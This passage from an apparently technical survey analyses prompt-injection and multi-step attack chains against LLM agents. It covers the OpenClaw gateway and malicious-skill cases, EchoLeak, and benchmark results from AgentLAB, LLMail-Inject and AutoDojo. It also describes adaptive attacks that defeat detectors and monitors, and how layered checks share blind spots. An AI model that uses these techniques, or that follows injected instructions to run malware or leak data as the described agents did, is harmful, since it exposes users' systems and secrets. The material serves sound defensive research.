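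The gateway chain fits P1 less neatly because the first tool call only exposes a token. P1 has to be combined with P3, in which an attacker uses one tool to create the conditions for using another. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a communication tool that yields credentials for a cloud service, and note that the individual steps can look harmless. Their other two paths cover poisoned search indexes and attacks that spread between agents.

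P1 treats the tool command and its effect as immediate, so it combines the agent-tool and agent-execution boundaries. This makes failures harder to diagnose, because a system with no sandbox would get the same label as one whose sandbox failed. The boundary model separates these cases, but it doesn't cover persistence or what the attacker does after gaining control. The stage models are more useful for those questions.

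### What the published cases leave out

The paper that introduced the promptware model applies it to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 covered four or more stages, and none covered more than five. Cases from 2025 and January 2026 make up 21 of the 36, and 15 of those covered four or more stages.

The share of cases with four or more stages rose from none of three in 2023 to about 58% in 2024 and 71% afterwards. Attacks may well be getting more elaborate, because agents now have more tools, memory and connections for an attacker to use. But there are only three cases from 2023, and the rise from 58% to 71% would change noticeably if a few cases had more or fewer stages. Researchers also choose what to attempt and publish, and demonstrations with more stages attract more attention.

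Only three of the 36 entries list a direct prompt or message as the entry point. Most begin with a web page, an email, a document or similar content. Chains in which the user is the attacker are therefore a small part of this collection, even though Jing and colleagues call sequential escalation common. One possible reason is that an injection hidden in an email makes a more alarming report, since the victim has done nothing wrong. Another is that many of the products are personal assistants, whose users have little reason to attack them. Users of a company's customer-facing agent have more reason to attack it, but the company has no obligation to publish their attempts.

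The sample is skewed in other ways too. Open-source software is easier to examine, and Liu and colleagues succeeded far more often when they could read an application's code. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026, which drew unusual attention from security researchers. Those who report flaws may also have something to sell, and this affects which flaws they look for. JFrog's report on Vanna, for example, ends by recommending the company's own code scanner for this type of flaw. That doesn't make the finding less sound, since the report includes the vulnerable code.

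In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) started from complaints by OpenClaw's users and developers. They searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related, and kept 342 reports that described a concrete concern. In these they identified 521 instances of known types of software weakness. They caution that these are reports, not verified exploits.

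Access problems were the largest group, at 35.3% of instances. They included gateways left open to the internet, weak passwords and agents with broad permissions. Sensitive data ending up in the wrong place made up 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. Unsafe execution, which covers untrusted skills and plug-ins, accounted for 11.7%. One Reddit post mentioned over 900 exposed, misconfigured gateways that were leaking keys and chats. If that is accurate, an attacker could have found many OpenClaw installations to exploit without a chain.

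Akhond and colleagues then describe six ways in which ordinary weaknesses become more serious in an agent:

- outside content shapes the agent's behaviour instead of remaining data;
- the agent uses a tool with broader privileges than the request needs;
- secrets and private data stay in the context or memory and later leak out;
- third-party skills and plug-ins inherit the agent's trust;
- an agent that runs unattended repeats an expensive action;
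- nobody can see or approve what the agent is doing.

The first two correspond to steps in the published chains. The others are conditions that make an attack easier or its effects worse, and several need no attacker. One user's agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Another user's agent sent messages through Discord and Instagram without permission. In an example that Akhond and colleagues built with dummy secrets, a user asks OpenClaw to debug a project. The agent reads a settings file and includes the passwords from it in its answer.

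These mechanisms are an interpretation of the reports, so they don't establish how often one failure led to the next. Reddit users vary in how much they know about security, and some may post about attacks they have only read about. But the reports cover everyday mistakes that rarely appear in researchers' write-ups.

Problems with logging, alerts and oversight, the last mechanism on the list, made up only 3.5% of the instances, but they may also explain part of why so few real victims are reported, because they determine whether a victim can report an attack. Developers working on one of the GitHub issues found that poor logging had made prompt injection harder to detect and analyse, and they improved the logging. Without a record linking the prompt, the tool call and the command, an owner whose computer ran an attacker's program might never learn that the attack began with a message to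 the agent.

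## How often chains succeed, and how to measure them

The published chains show that a user's message can lead to code running on a server, but not how often this would happen. Most tests report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate doesn't show where the failed attempts stopped. Suppose attacks succeed 12% of the time against each of two assistants. The first has a model that doesn't follow most of the malicious instructions. The second has a model that follows all of them, and only its sandbox prevents harm, so one mistake in the sandbox's settings would expose it to nearly every attack.

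Some tests discard this information when they score an attempt. *Divide and Inject* (2026) studies whether agents piece together an injection that an attacker has split into fragments. Its first judge gives a confidence level and a one-sentence reason, but the verdict can only be "Success" or "Failure". The verdict is "Failure" both when an agent refuses and when it follows the injection but acts on the wrong content.

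### Three conditional rates

A developer can find out where attempts stop by measuring one rate for each boundary:

- *c*, the share of attempts in which the attacker takes control of the agent;
- *m*, the share of attempts with control in which the agent goes on to misuse a tool;
- *e*, the share of attempts with tool misuse in which the misuse has an unsafe effect.

The rates *m* and *e* are conditional, because they count only attempts that got through the stage before. The success rate of the whole chain is

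*p* = *c* × *m* × *e*.

With invented rates for the sales assistant, 1,000 attempts would go like this:

| Stage | Rate | Attempts that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| The customer takes control of the agent | *c* = 0.3 | 300 |
| The agent misuses a tool | *m* = 0.8 | 240 |
| The misuse has an unsafe effect | *e* = 0.5 | 120 |

The chain succeeds 12% of the time. If the company halves *c* to 0.15, for example by switching to a better-trained model, the chain succeeds 6% of the time. In theory, halving *m* or *e* would have the same result.

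This assumes the other two rates stay the same, but they may not. A filter that stops the clumsier half of the messages lets through the more skilful ones, whose senders may also be better at steering tool calls. In that case *m* would rise as *c* fell, and the company would gain less than it expected.

The formula also assumes that every attack passes through the same stages in order, but McHugh notes that attacks may skip stages. OpenClaw's gateway chain, for instance, hardly needed the model after its first tool call. If a system has several routes to the same harm, it needs a separate set of rates for each one.

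Later rates are harder to measure because fewer attempts get that far. If the company ran only 100 attempts, it would have to estimate *e* from about 24 of them, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. It could get more data by giving the Python tool harmful scripts without fooling the model first, but a tester's scripts may differ from those a hijacked model would write. STAC used a similar shortcut, with fabricated histories that placed the agent just before the harmful call.

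### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For the sales assistant, a 12% chance per attempt becomes about 72% over ten attempts. Halving the rate per attempt to 6% only lowers the ten-attempt figure to about 46%. To halve the original 72%, the company would have to cut the rate per attempt to about 4.4%.

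Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from refusals, as STAC's planner did when it raised its success rate over three live turns, so later attempts may do better than the first. But some defences block repeated attempts. If the company suspended an account after three failures, an attacker with one account would have about a 32% chance instead of 72%. And if the outcome depended entirely on the wording, sending the same message ten times would work no more often than sending it once. The formula is a useful illustration, but the real chance could be higher or lower.

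### Where attacks on an email assistant stopped

A final success rate can hide where attempts ended. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released data from a challenge in which participants wrote emails meant to make an assistant misuse its email tool. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) worked out where the 461,640 submissions ended. The table gives the second paper's figures, except for the first row, which is the remainder.

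| Where the submission ended | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|
| The assistant never retrieved the email | 1.84% |
| A defence detected the email | 49.66% |
| The email got past the defences, but the assistant made no tool call | 46.80% |
| The assistant made a tool call with the wrong content | 0.71% |
| The assistant made a tool call with the wrong destination | 0.27% |
| The attack fully succeeded | 0.72% |

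These shares imply that about 49% of the retrieved emails got past the defences, 3.5% of those led to a tool call, and 42% of those calls did exactly what the attacker wanted. The detectors missed about half of the emails they should have caught, and the final success rate was as low as 0.72% mostly because the assistant rarely made a tool call in response to the emails that got through. Participants still succeeded more than 3,300 times.

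The challenge had two phases, and the share of full successes fell from 0.814% in Phase 1 to 0.337% in Phase 2. The share of emails that got past the defences barely changed (50.6% and 48.5%), so better detection explains little of this drop. The share with a tool call fell much more, from 11.1% to 6.3%. These tool-call shares are far higher than those in the table, probably because they include calls triggered by emails that a defence had detected. Anyone publishing a rate for one stage should therefore say which attempts it covers.

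Results from one batch of attacks may also not carry over to the next. Hashmi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which emails would fully succeed. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of successes it finds with the share of its predicted successes that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored only 0.167 when they mixed the two phases for training and testing, and 0 when they trained it on Phase 1 and tested it on Phase 2.

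All these attacks are indirect, and the worst outcome is an unwanted email, so the sales-data company can't use the figures to estimate how often a customer's message would lead to code execution.

### Eighteen models in July 2025

Another set of widely quotable figures comes from Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, who tried to make agents install malware on the computer they ran on. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three situations:

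- In direct injection, the malicious instructions were in the user's message. This worked on 17 models (94.4%).
- In poisoned retrieval, an innocent user asked a question and the agent looked up a document containing the instructions in invisible text. This worked on 15 models (83.3%).
- In the third situation, one agent read the poisoned document and asked a second agent, which could run commands, to carry out the instructions. This worked on all 18 models (100%).

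These percentages are shares of models, not of attempts. Lupinacci and colleagues wrote six malicious prompts by combining two persuasive messages with three ways of unpacking and starting the malware. They ran each prompt up to three times and called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded. The attack could therefore fail in 17 of 18 runs and the model would still count as vulnerable.

This label covers a wide range of results for individual prompts. In the direct test, GPT-4o-mini ran the malware for all six prompts, Claude 4 Sonnet for one, and Llama 4 for none. Across all the models, the attack succeeded at least once in about three-quarters of the model-prompt combinations. This isn't a success rate per attempt, since each combination could have had three runs.

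The test mostly measured *c* and *m*. The agents had a tool for running terminal commands on an ordinary Linux system, with a normal user's permissions and apparently no sandbox, so little could stop the malware once an agent called it. In the direct test, five models ran the malware even though they had recognised the request as malicious, so recognising an attack and stopping it need to be measured separately.

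The results depended partly on the tool. For three of the models, the researchers replaced the terminal tool with one that only checked whether a network address responded. Direct injection and poisoned retrieval still worked because the agent passed on an address with a second command attached. The attack through another agent failed because the second agent extracted the address and ignored the rest, but this attack worked again with a file-search tool that has an option for running commands.

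The models date from November 2024 to July 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The study is good evidence that agents at that time could be dangerous when given a terminal and no further protection, but it doesn't measure the risk from current agents.

### AgentLAB and long attacks

*AgentLAB*, a benchmark released by Jiang, Wang and colleagues in February 2026, measures attacks that unfold over several turns. It has 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments. One language model plans each attack, a second carries it out and adapts to the agent's replies, and a third judges whether it worked. The attacker gets between 5 and 20 turns, depending on the type of attack.

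In two of the five attack types, the user is the attacker. In intent hijacking, the user persuades the agent to carry out a harmful task. In tool chaining, the user leads it through calls that look harmless individually, as in STAC. In the other three types, the attacker controls content that the agent reads. Objective drifting gradually changes the agent's goal, task injection adds a harmful task to the user's own, and memory poisoning puts false notes in the agent's memory for later. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

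| Agent's model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 86.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 94.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 73.7 | 21.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 95.9 | 15.8 | 43.1 | 67.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27.2 | 73.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 38.8 |

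Jiang and colleagues also give an overall rate for each model. The 69.9% they give for GPT-5.1 looks like a mistake. The other five models' overall rates are plain averages of the five columns, and the same calculation for GPT-5.1 gives 60.2%.

The differences between attacks are more informative than the averages. Every task injection failed against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but almost three-quarters of the tool chains succeeded, so a test of injections alone would have made the model look safe. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its training helped it resist open persuasion but not a task split into harmless-looking calls. The benchmark counts only complete successes, so it can't show how far the failed chains got.

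Multi-turn injections succeeded more often than one-shot injections against some models. The success rate against GPT-5.1 rose from 2.1% with a one-shot injection to 21.5% with the multi-turn version. Against Gemini 3 Flash, it rose only from 41.0% to 43.1%, and neither version ever worked against Claude.

The study's defences gave mixed results. Adding safety reminders to Claude's instructions cut intent hijacking from 27.2% to 6.9%, but tool chaining only from 73.3% to 57.9%. On GPT-5.1, Llama Guard, a classifier that looks for malicious prompts, worked better against tool chaining, which fell from 94.6% to 48.6%, than against intent hijacking, which fell from 59.8% to 55.4%. A detector that scanned tool results for instructions cut task injection on GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences against one-shot attacks don't transfer reliably to long ones. This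 is true of the defences as a whole, though the detector did well against some long attacks.

The models tested in AgentLAB are no longer the newest either. Success rates were much lower in the rerun of STAC on newer models, but the test conditions were different.

### What counts as a success

The measured success rate also depends on what testers count as an attack. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) turn existing tests of agents' usefulness into tests of indirect injection, and ask what the writer of each piece of text had the right to decide. A CV that tells the agent to hire the applicant is an injection, because applicants don't make hiring decisions. A CV that exaggerates the applicant's qualifications isn't an injection, even if it misleads the agent, because applicants may describe their own qualifications. Without this rule, a benchmark would mix injection with ordinary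 dishonesty. Wang and colleagues report that no defence they tested was consistently strong on both security and usefulness.

The same rule would help with direct attacks. A customer exceeds their authority by posing as an analyst to see other shops' sales, but not by lying about why they want a chart of their own sales.

Collections of only successful attacks can't show how often attacks succeed. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) contains 479 attacks on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each paired with a harmless version of the same task. The paper selected attacks that had succeeded, and warns that its numbers aren't success rates. It also notes that knowing an attack succeeded doesn't tell a developer which pending action a monitor should have stopped. The stage counts in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) also leave out failed attacks.

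### Metrics for the whole chain

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose several metrics that developers can calculate from an agent's logs. The Unsafe Action Rate (UAR) is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy:

UAR = (scenarios with a violation) / (all scenarios).

The Policy Adherence Rate (PAR) is the share of individual actions that comply with policy. It can make the same test look much safer than the UAR does. Suppose the sales assistant makes five tool calls in each of 100 hostile conversations, and 12 conversations contain one forbidden call. The UAR is 12%, but the PAR is 97.6%, because 488 of the 500 calls complied. The UAR is more useful for judging chains, since an attacker may need only one forbidden call.

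Dehghantanha and Homayoun also suggest separate UARs for particular kinds of violation. With one for tool misuse and another for unsafe effects, the company could work out part of the chain. In the invented example, these would be 24% and 12%, and dividing the second by the first gives *e* = 0.5. To separate *c* from *m*, someone would still have to judge whether the agent had taken on the attacker's task before it called a tool.

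Privilege Escalation Distance (PED) describes the system's design instead of its behaviour in tests. The developer draws a graph of everything that can influence something else, and finds the shortest path from any untrusted input *u* to any privileged action *π*:

PED = min dist(*u*, *π*).

For the sales assistant with the unrestricted query tool, the path could take three steps, from the customer's message to the model, to the query tool, and to other shops' records. If the company restricts the query tool, the shortest remaining path might take four steps and go through the Python tool and the stolen database password. A higher PED means more steps between the attacker and the harm.

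PED's weakness is that it normally counts every step equally, so an approval gate where employees click "yes" without looking adds as much distance as a good sandbox. A developer who has measured the conditional rates could instead give each step a length of −log(rate). Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the rates, so the shortest path would be the attack most likely to succeed.

Other metrics cover the consequences. Time-to-Contain measures how long an operator or an automatic switch takes to stop an incident, and Cost-Exploit Susceptibility estimates how much money an attacker could make the agent spend in a given period. The Out-of-Role Action Rate is the share of actions that the agent's role or tools don't allow. It would not count a refund that the payment tool permits but the customer isn't owed.

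Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend repeating each test case and counting the attack as successful if any run succeeds. This is a sensible way to account for attackers who keep trying, but only if the report gives the number of runs, as *The Dark Side of LLMs* did. They also suggest labelling outcomes as success, partial or fail, but would normally count partial outcomes as failures when calculating metrics. Keeping them separate would preserve information about where chains stop.

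Few benchmarks collect all this, and Jing and colleagues observe that many still test one boundary at a time. They consider the benchmarks for user-agent and system-environment attacks relatively mature. They want future benchmarks to record the first boundary that fails and any that fail later, and to measure both the local compromise and its eventual effects.

### Finding the primary boundary in a trace

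After a real incident, an investigator usually starts with the damage and has to work back to its cause. In the case of the sales assistant, the evidence might appear in this order:

1. The database log shows that someone used the company's own password to read every shop's records.
2. The server's process log shows that the login came from a script that the Python tool was running.
3. The agent's log contains the same script as the argument of a tool call, which the model made just after the query tool had refused to return other shops' rows.
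4. The prompt for that call includes a customer's claim to be one of the company's analysts, while the login record identifies the customer as a shop.

The investigator then compares each transfer with its interface contract, starting with the earliest. The message came from a shop but gained an analyst's authority, so the primary boundary is user-agent. If the customer had made an ordinary request and the agent had read the false claim in a document, the primary boundary would have been system-environment, even though the script and database records would have looked the same.

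This works only if the logs connect the steps. Each record needs a time and an identifier that links it to the one before, along with the following details:

| Step | What to record | What it helps the investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Full text, verified sender and session | Who wrote the message and what they could ask for |
| Prompt | Every piece of text the model received, with its source | Which content could have influenced the decision |
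| Tool call | Tool, full arguments, and the user it acted for | Whether the agent exceeded the request |
| Checks | Result of each validation or approval, and who gave it | Whether a safeguard failed or was missing |
| Execution | Credentials used, files changed and network connections | What actually happened |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of what to log includes most of these details, as well as the versions of the model, prompts and policies. They also note that an attacker might try to hide evidence of the attack, so the agent and the code it runs shouldn't be able to edit the logs. The logs will contain private messages and possibly passwords, so the company also has to restrict who can read them.

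Even a complete log doesn't prove which text caused a tool call, because the model processed the whole prompt. An investigator can test a suspected cause by rerunning the agent in a safe copy of the system, with and without the suspicious message. Each version needs several runs because the model's output can vary.

*AgentTracer* (2026) automates part of this work for indirect injections. It links an agent's tool calls and traces them back to the text that redirected the agent, using the reasoning that many agents record before each call. It is less effective without this record, so a company whose model provider hides the reasoning may find an attack harder to investigate.

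An attack can also begin in an earlier conversation. If the trace leads back to a stored note, *AgentTracer* can search older logs for the tool call that created or changed it and continue tracing from there. In an exploratory test on 45 such cases, it found the correct injection point more than 85% of the time. A company that deletes its logs after a week would lose the start of any chain that began with a note stored more than a week earlier.

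## Why a defence at one interface misses the chain

After an attack on the sales assistant, an investigator can compare the customer's login, the conversation, the tool calls and the database log. A check that runs during the attack often has only one of these to go on. The argument against relying on such single-interface defences has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A local check sees only what crosses its own interface.
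2. Once an attacker controls the agent, its later requests can be well formed and permitted.
3. So a check at a later interface may have nothing to detect.

Jing and colleagues similarly argue that if an agent can't reliably separate instructions from data at the user-agent boundary, its later safeguards are already at a disadvantage.

### What a local check sees

EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Labs demonstrated in Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, supports the first premise. The attacker sends an email that contains invisible instructions, and nobody has to open it. When the user later asks Copilot to summarise recent emails, Copilot retrieves this one too and follows the instructions. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains sensitive text from the user's other emails. When the user's browser requests the image, it sends that text to the attacker.

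In the conference talk *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*, Schneider points out that each component had passed its security review. The mail system authenticated the email, the retrieval step filtered what it fetched, and the tool connectors checked permissions. This understates the failure of Copilot, which treated a stranger's email as instructions, but none of the other components could detect that. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its servers.

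Suwansathit and colleagues similarly explain that OpenClaw's gateway chain worked because no single check covered the whole path from the agent's tool call to the command on the owner's computer.

However, the first premise describes how developers usually build checks, and they can build them differently. OpenClaw lets an agent in one session send a message to an agent in another. It used to store these messages as if the user had typed them, so an attacker who influenced one agent could give orders to others with the user's authority. The developers couldn't easily change the "user" label, because model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant. Instead, they added a separate record of whether each message came from an outside user, another session or the system itself, so any software that reads the record can distinguish them.

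### What a controlled agent asks for

Whether the second premise holds depends on what the attacker wants. If the query tool can read every shop's rows, the customer who poses as an analyst needs only a call that a real analyst might also have caused, so a check on that call would find nothing wrong. The customer's script, however, needs the database password and a network connection, neither of which is needed to draw a bar chart. A check at the agent-execution boundary could stop the script without access to the conversation.

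The conclusion therefore follows for harm that an attacker can do using only permitted requests. Any other harm requires the agent to break a rule after the attacker takes control, and a later check can detect that violation. The check can still fail if the attack bypasses it or if it wrongly classifies the violation as permitted.

### Above, beside and below the policy

Suwansathit and colleagues classify attacks on OpenClaw by where they get past its policy, the rules for which commands and tools the agent may use.

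An attack from above persuades the model to make a call that the policy permits. Many policies permit a tool in general and leave the model to decide when its use is appropriate, so an attacker who controls the model also controls that decision. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that a manipulated model may also use a tool that the policy would otherwise have denied. This can hold where the policy leaves the decision to the model, but not where a rule forbids the tool outright, because that rule applies whatever the model has read.

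An attack that goes around the defended interface does its harm where the defence's policy doesn't apply. By February 2026, someone had published a skill called yahoofinance in OpenClaw's community registry that claimed to provide financial data but had no such function. OpenClaw loaded a skill's instruction file into the model's prompt without distinguishing it from the owner's instructions, so the skill's text had the same authority as the owner's.

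The file listed another program as a requirement for the finance commands and gave separate installation steps for Windows and macOS. The agent would relay these steps, and a user who trusted it would run the attacker's program by hand. On Windows, the program came in an archive with apparently encrypted contents. On macOS, the user had to run a command that displayed a plausible web address, while a disguised part of the command fetched a script from elsewhere. The skill itself contained no harmful program, so a scan of the registry would have found nothing to flag.

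OpenClaw's command filter, approvals and sandbox all govern what the agent runs. None of them applied here, because it was the user who ran the program. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore recommend defences that act before the agent reads a skill:

- reviewing skills before publication;
- signing them, so that OpenClaw can verify that a skill matches the registry's copy;
- labelling their text in the prompt as third-party.

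Signing alone wouldn't have helped in this case, because the registry's copy was the malicious one.

An attack from below gets through the policy check by exploiting a mistake in it, as when OpenClaw's filter interpreted commands differently from the shell. This is the only one of the three attacks that developers can fix entirely within the check. A perfect command filter would still approve a permitted command that an attacker had persuaded the agent to run, and it would never check a program that the user started.

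### Checks with a shared blind spot

A natural response is to add more checks, which is known as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as having several protections, so that a system stays safe even if some fail. In one of its examples, if failures are independent, the chance that every protection fails at once is one in ten billion.

That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a company has three checks, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that pass all three is

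0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If all three checks miss the same attacks, 10% of attacks get through, the same share as with a single check.

Checks can fail together even if they share no code, training or developers, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose each of the three checks has the same chance θ(*x*) of missing attack *x*. If their misses are otherwise independent, the share of attacks that pass all three is the average of θ(*x*)³. This is at least as large as the cube of the average θ(*x*), and the two are equal only if every attack is equally hard to recognise.

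The gap can be large. Suppose one attack in ten is well disguised, and each check misses 91% of the disguised attacks but only 1% of the rest. Each check still misses 10% overall, but about 7.5% of attacks now pass all three. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) traces this idea to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that independently written programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. Knight and Leveson measured such failures in programs written by different people for the same task.

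A checker that uses a model similar to the agent's may also miss the attacks that fool the agent. Suppose the sales-data company uses a second copy of the assistant's model as a reviewer to approve each database query. Both copies have the same training, so a story that convinces the assistant that a customer is an analyst will probably convince the reviewer too. Hiding the conversation from the reviewer would prevent the customer from persuading it, but would also remove the evidence that the request came from a customer.

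Choosing a reviewer model from another vendor may help less than hoped. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cites research in which models from different vendors agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong. It also cites a finding that models oversee each other less well when they share more errors.

A test of jailbreak defences suggests some caution about blaming similar design, though. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) included two probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity. Both read the same model, at different depths, and were trained on the same data, so they were the most likely pair to share a blind spot. They were vulnerable on the same harmful behaviours more consistently than any other pair, with a correlation of 0.646 (1 would be a perfect match), but this was only 0.026 higher than would be expected if their similar design made no difference.

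What the company should do depends on the cause. If the cause is similar design, replacing one check with a different kind of model should help. If some attacks are hard for anything that judges text to catch, the company needs a check that doesn't judge text, such as a database rule tied to the customer's login.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The calculations above treat attacks as fixed, but an attacker who fails can change the attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In each case the attacker tried an input, used the result to improve it, and repeated this. Nasr and colleagues drew on four ways of finding improvements:

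- calculating from a model's internals which changes to the text would help;
- training a model to write attacks by rewarding it when they succeed;
- having a model make variations on the most successful attempts so far;
- asking people, through an online competition with more than 500 participants.

The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One detector, PIGuard, did better than the others, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

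Against models trained on known attacks, the attacker that learned from rewards succeeded mostly by imitating system messages. Other successful attacks were less obvious. Prompt Sandwiching, a defence, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to remind the model of its real task. The attackers presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before that task, so the reminder didn't help. Many of the attacks that got past detectors showed no clear intention to override the user's request. One described deleting a file as company policy for rescheduling meetings.

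The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from an injection. Attackers who didn't know about the second run succeeded 76% of the time. Attackers who knew told the agent to behave normally if it was only summarising, and succeeded 95% of the time.

Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Unlike a customer, the attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the automated tests of detectors they could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. But in a selected subset of the tests, people succeeded in every case while the automated search succeeded in 69%, so a defence that survives an automated attack may still fail against a person.

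*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less to work with. The attacker wasn't told which defence the agent had, could see only whether an attack worked, and had six rounds to improve it. The study tested ten defences on five models. The table compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones in both studies, and the *AutoDojo* figures are for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | What it does | Tested by | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
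|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks passages in the prompt to separate trusted from untrusted text | Nasr and colleagues | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Nasr and colleagues | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections in what the agent reads | Ma and colleagues | 0.0% | 28.0% |
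| DataFilter | Removes injections from what the agent reads | Ma and colleagues | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Detects injections in what the agent reads | Ma and colleagues | 7.2% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and the results were less dramatic on other models. PIGuard's rate rose only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded just 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence would have looked good in that test.

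Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are riskier. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of tasks where the user had specified exactly what to do. The rate was 54.2% where the user had left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An attacker can add the malicious action to the list as another item. The second premise applies here, because the agent is supposed to act on the list and the detector has no obvious override to find.

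The latest of these tests targeted models rather than added defences. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating agents that shared notes on what had worked. The agents had up to 320 attempts to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's task, such as a tool for recording a patient's blood pressure when the task was to book a tutoring session. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios, and the other six models resisted in 1% to 10%.

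The attacker's ability made a large difference. With 150 attempts, Argon resisted the attack in 87% of scenarios when the attacking agents also ran on Argon, but in all of them when the attackers ran on any of three weaker Gemini models. As an attacker, Argon was good at making the unwanted call look necessary for the user's task. A developer who had tested only with the weaker attackers might have thought the problem was solved.

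These percentages don't measure real harm. The unwanted calls were harmless, so training against dangerous actions would not be expected to make a model refuse them, and Google DeepMind had switched off the safeguards it normally runs outside Gemini. In a smaller test with those safeguards on, a weaker attacker with 25 attempts succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on making the model itself more resistant.

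Almost all of this evidence concerns indirect injections or jailbreaks, but it is also relevant to a user who attacks a company's agent, because that user can adapt too. STAC's planner adapted in this way when it recovered from early refusals.

### When one sound barrier is enough

The best objection to the argument against local checks is that a chain needs every link, so a defender should need to break only one. In the formula *p* = *c* × *m* × *e*, if any factor is zero, *p* is zero, however badly the other defences perform. The objection is correct under the right conditions.

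The conditions come from an old idea in computer security called the reference monitor, a component that checks every access against a policy. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, list its three requirements: the system must always invoke it, nobody can tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. For an agent, the barrier must therefore lie on every route to the harm and enforce a rule the model can't change. OpenClaw's approvals failed the second condition because an attacker with a stolen token could rewrite them.

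All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke tried to recognise bad text or help the model resist it, and none was a barrier of this kind. Barriers outside the model have done better so far. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules on what the agent may do. Progent cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get past it succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, they tested only one small model and one hand-written adaptive attack, which may have done worse than the fixed attacks because it was poorly designed.

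*AutoDojo* provides broader evidence that restricting an agent's actions limits attacks. Three defences that do this, Progent, ROPE and DRIFT, kept the success rate of adaptive attacks at or below 11%, even for the vaguest requests. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so its result needs independent confirmation. These restrictions can also reduce the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes. With DRIFT, that share fell from 70.2% to 45.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

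Both studies assume that the user is honest, which seriously limits their relevance to sequential escalation. Some of these defences derive the agent's permissions from the user's request. If a customer asks for a comparison of every shop's sales, those permissions would include exactly the calls that the company wants to prevent. The company has to base its rule on something the customer can't influence.

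A barrier also fails if the attacker has another route. Schneider recommends drawing an attack tree, a diagram in which "and" joins the steps of one route and "or" joins alternative routes. Blocking one step closes its route, but the harm remains possible until every route has a blocked step. In EchoLeak, the data left through the user's browser, so limiting the network access of Copilot's own tools would not have stopped the leak.

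Schneider therefore looks for choke points, single controls that cover many attack routes, and suggests a list of permitted network destinations as one. But his attack tree shows that stolen data can still get past such a list, since an attacker may be able to encode it in a request to a permitted site.

Closing the most popular route may also prevent fewer attacks than its share of past attacks suggests. Suppose 12% of attempts against the sales assistant succeed, 8% through the query tool and 4% through a Python script. If the company fixes the query tool, the success rate may stay above 4%, because some customers who would have used it will try a script instead.

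The database is a good place for the sales-data company's barrier, because it could refuse to return any rows except the logged-in shop's. If the company also kept its own password off the assistant's server, neither the query tool nor a script could get the rival shops' records, however the customer had manipulated the model.

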